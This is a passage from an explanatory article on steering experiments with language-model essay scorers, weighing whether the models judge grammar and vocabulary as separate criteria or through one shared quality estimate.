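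| Comparison | Advantage of the matching direction, in points | Share of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| All models and directions | 0.007 | 1.7% |
| Seven models that agreed best with human marks | 0.011 | 1.9% |
| After removing what all the criteria's directions share | 0.006 | About 5% |
| After removing the overlap between the two directions compared | 0.013 | 4.5% |
| Most reliably measured quarter of the directions | 0.065 | 8.3% |

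The marks from the seven models in the second row correlated with the human marks at 0.6 or more. Their result suggests that poor scoring isn't the only reason for the small advantage, although the researchers chose the 0.6 cut-off after seeing the correlations.

The bottom row weakens the conclusion that matching hardly matters. It shows an advantage of 0.065, and the whole confidence interval (0.057 to 0.072) is above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. Most of the directions came from so few essays that noise may have hidden some of the advantage. The advantage was still small compared with the effect of pushing any of these directions, since a mismatched push raised the mark by 0.61 points and a matching one by 0.67.

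Results for individual pairs of criteria are less certain. For grammar versus vocabulary, the confidence interval ran from −0.018 to 0.112, so the data are compatible with no advantage or with an advantage more than twice the threshold.

Two further controls show that the marks didn't rise simply because the researchers disturbed the network. Random directions lowered the mark by 0.10 points on average. The direction that the probes used to predict human marks raised it by 0.13, less than the criterion directions did at every strength tested. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' marks may depend more on surface features than on the information about quality that a probe can detect.

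### Could the criteria still be separate?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control that several criteria can operate. But they measured only the overall mark, and a model with completely separate criteria could have produced the same result. The table shows how three imaginary scorers would respond to an essay with poor grammar.

| How the scorer works | Effect of pushing grammar | Effect of pushing vocabulary |
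|---|---|---|
| Judges grammar and vocabulary separately and adds the results | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Has one estimate of quality, which both directions raise | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Bases the mark on the weakest criterion | +0.3 | 0 |

The steering results are evidence against the scorer in the bottom row, but they don't distinguish between the other two. When a scorer adds up separate judgments, steering vocabulary changes the score by the same amount whether or not the grammar is poor.

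Removing what the directions share doesn't solve the problem, because we would expect the effect on the mark to disappear with either kind of scorer. Suppose grammar and vocabulary have separate directions with equal effects. Their shared part is their average, and subtracting it from the grammar direction leaves a change towards better grammar and worse vocabulary, so the two effects on the mark cancel.

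Asking the models for a separate grammar mark would be a better test. Pushing vocabulary would raise that mark if the scorer forms a single estimate of quality, but leave it unchanged if the scorer judges grammar and vocabulary separately.

The edits may also have made the directions look more alike than they are. Llama produced every altered version by rewriting a student's original, so every direction includes any difference between the students' writing and Llama's. Having Llama rewrite the originals without making them worse would show how much this matters.

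If later work confirms a shared control, researchers will need human marks for each trait to interpret it. The model might merge criteria that people keep apart, or it might reproduce the halo effect in human marking. Huang and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations because their human raters gave only overall marks.

These results also can't show how current commercial scorers work, because all 25 models are small, none had been trained to follow instructions, and all received the same request. A larger model that has learned to follow a rubric might separate the criteria better. Researchers could apply the same methods to such a model only if they had access to its activations, which companies generally don't provide for their best models.

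### What a correlation with grammar can mean

A fall in a model's marks as errors increase doesn't show that the model has a grammar criterion. A scorer that adds separate judgments would produce this correlation, but so would one that makes a single estimate of quality. If each standard deviation of errors lowers the mark by 0.3 points and each standard deviation of vocabulary raises it by 0.3, a regression would give the two features weights of −0.3 and 0.3 for either scorer. The weights therefore can't show whether the model makes one judgment or several.

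Language models seem to represent grammar in some form. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language model* (2026) reports a representation of grammaticality that generalizes across many grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, across languages. But a model could represent grammaticality without using it as a separate criterion when scoring essays. BERT, for example, represented phrase boundaries but could predict words without them.

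The distinction matters when a teacher wants a model to ignore grammar. If the model judges grammar separately, an instruction might remove that judgment and leave the rest of the mark unchanged, but if errors lower a general estimate of quality, there may be no separate judgment to remove. Jadhav and colleagues found that models still penalized errors after being told to ignore grammar. This fits a general estimate, but the models may instead have followed the instruction imperfectly.

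Test designers can separate the scoring criteria themselves instead of relying on the model to do it. According to Huang and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into components and lets each feature derived from a language model affect the score through only one of them. Designers can then measure how much each component contributes. But a feature assigned to grammar may also respond to other qualities of an essay, so designers would still need to test it with edited essays.
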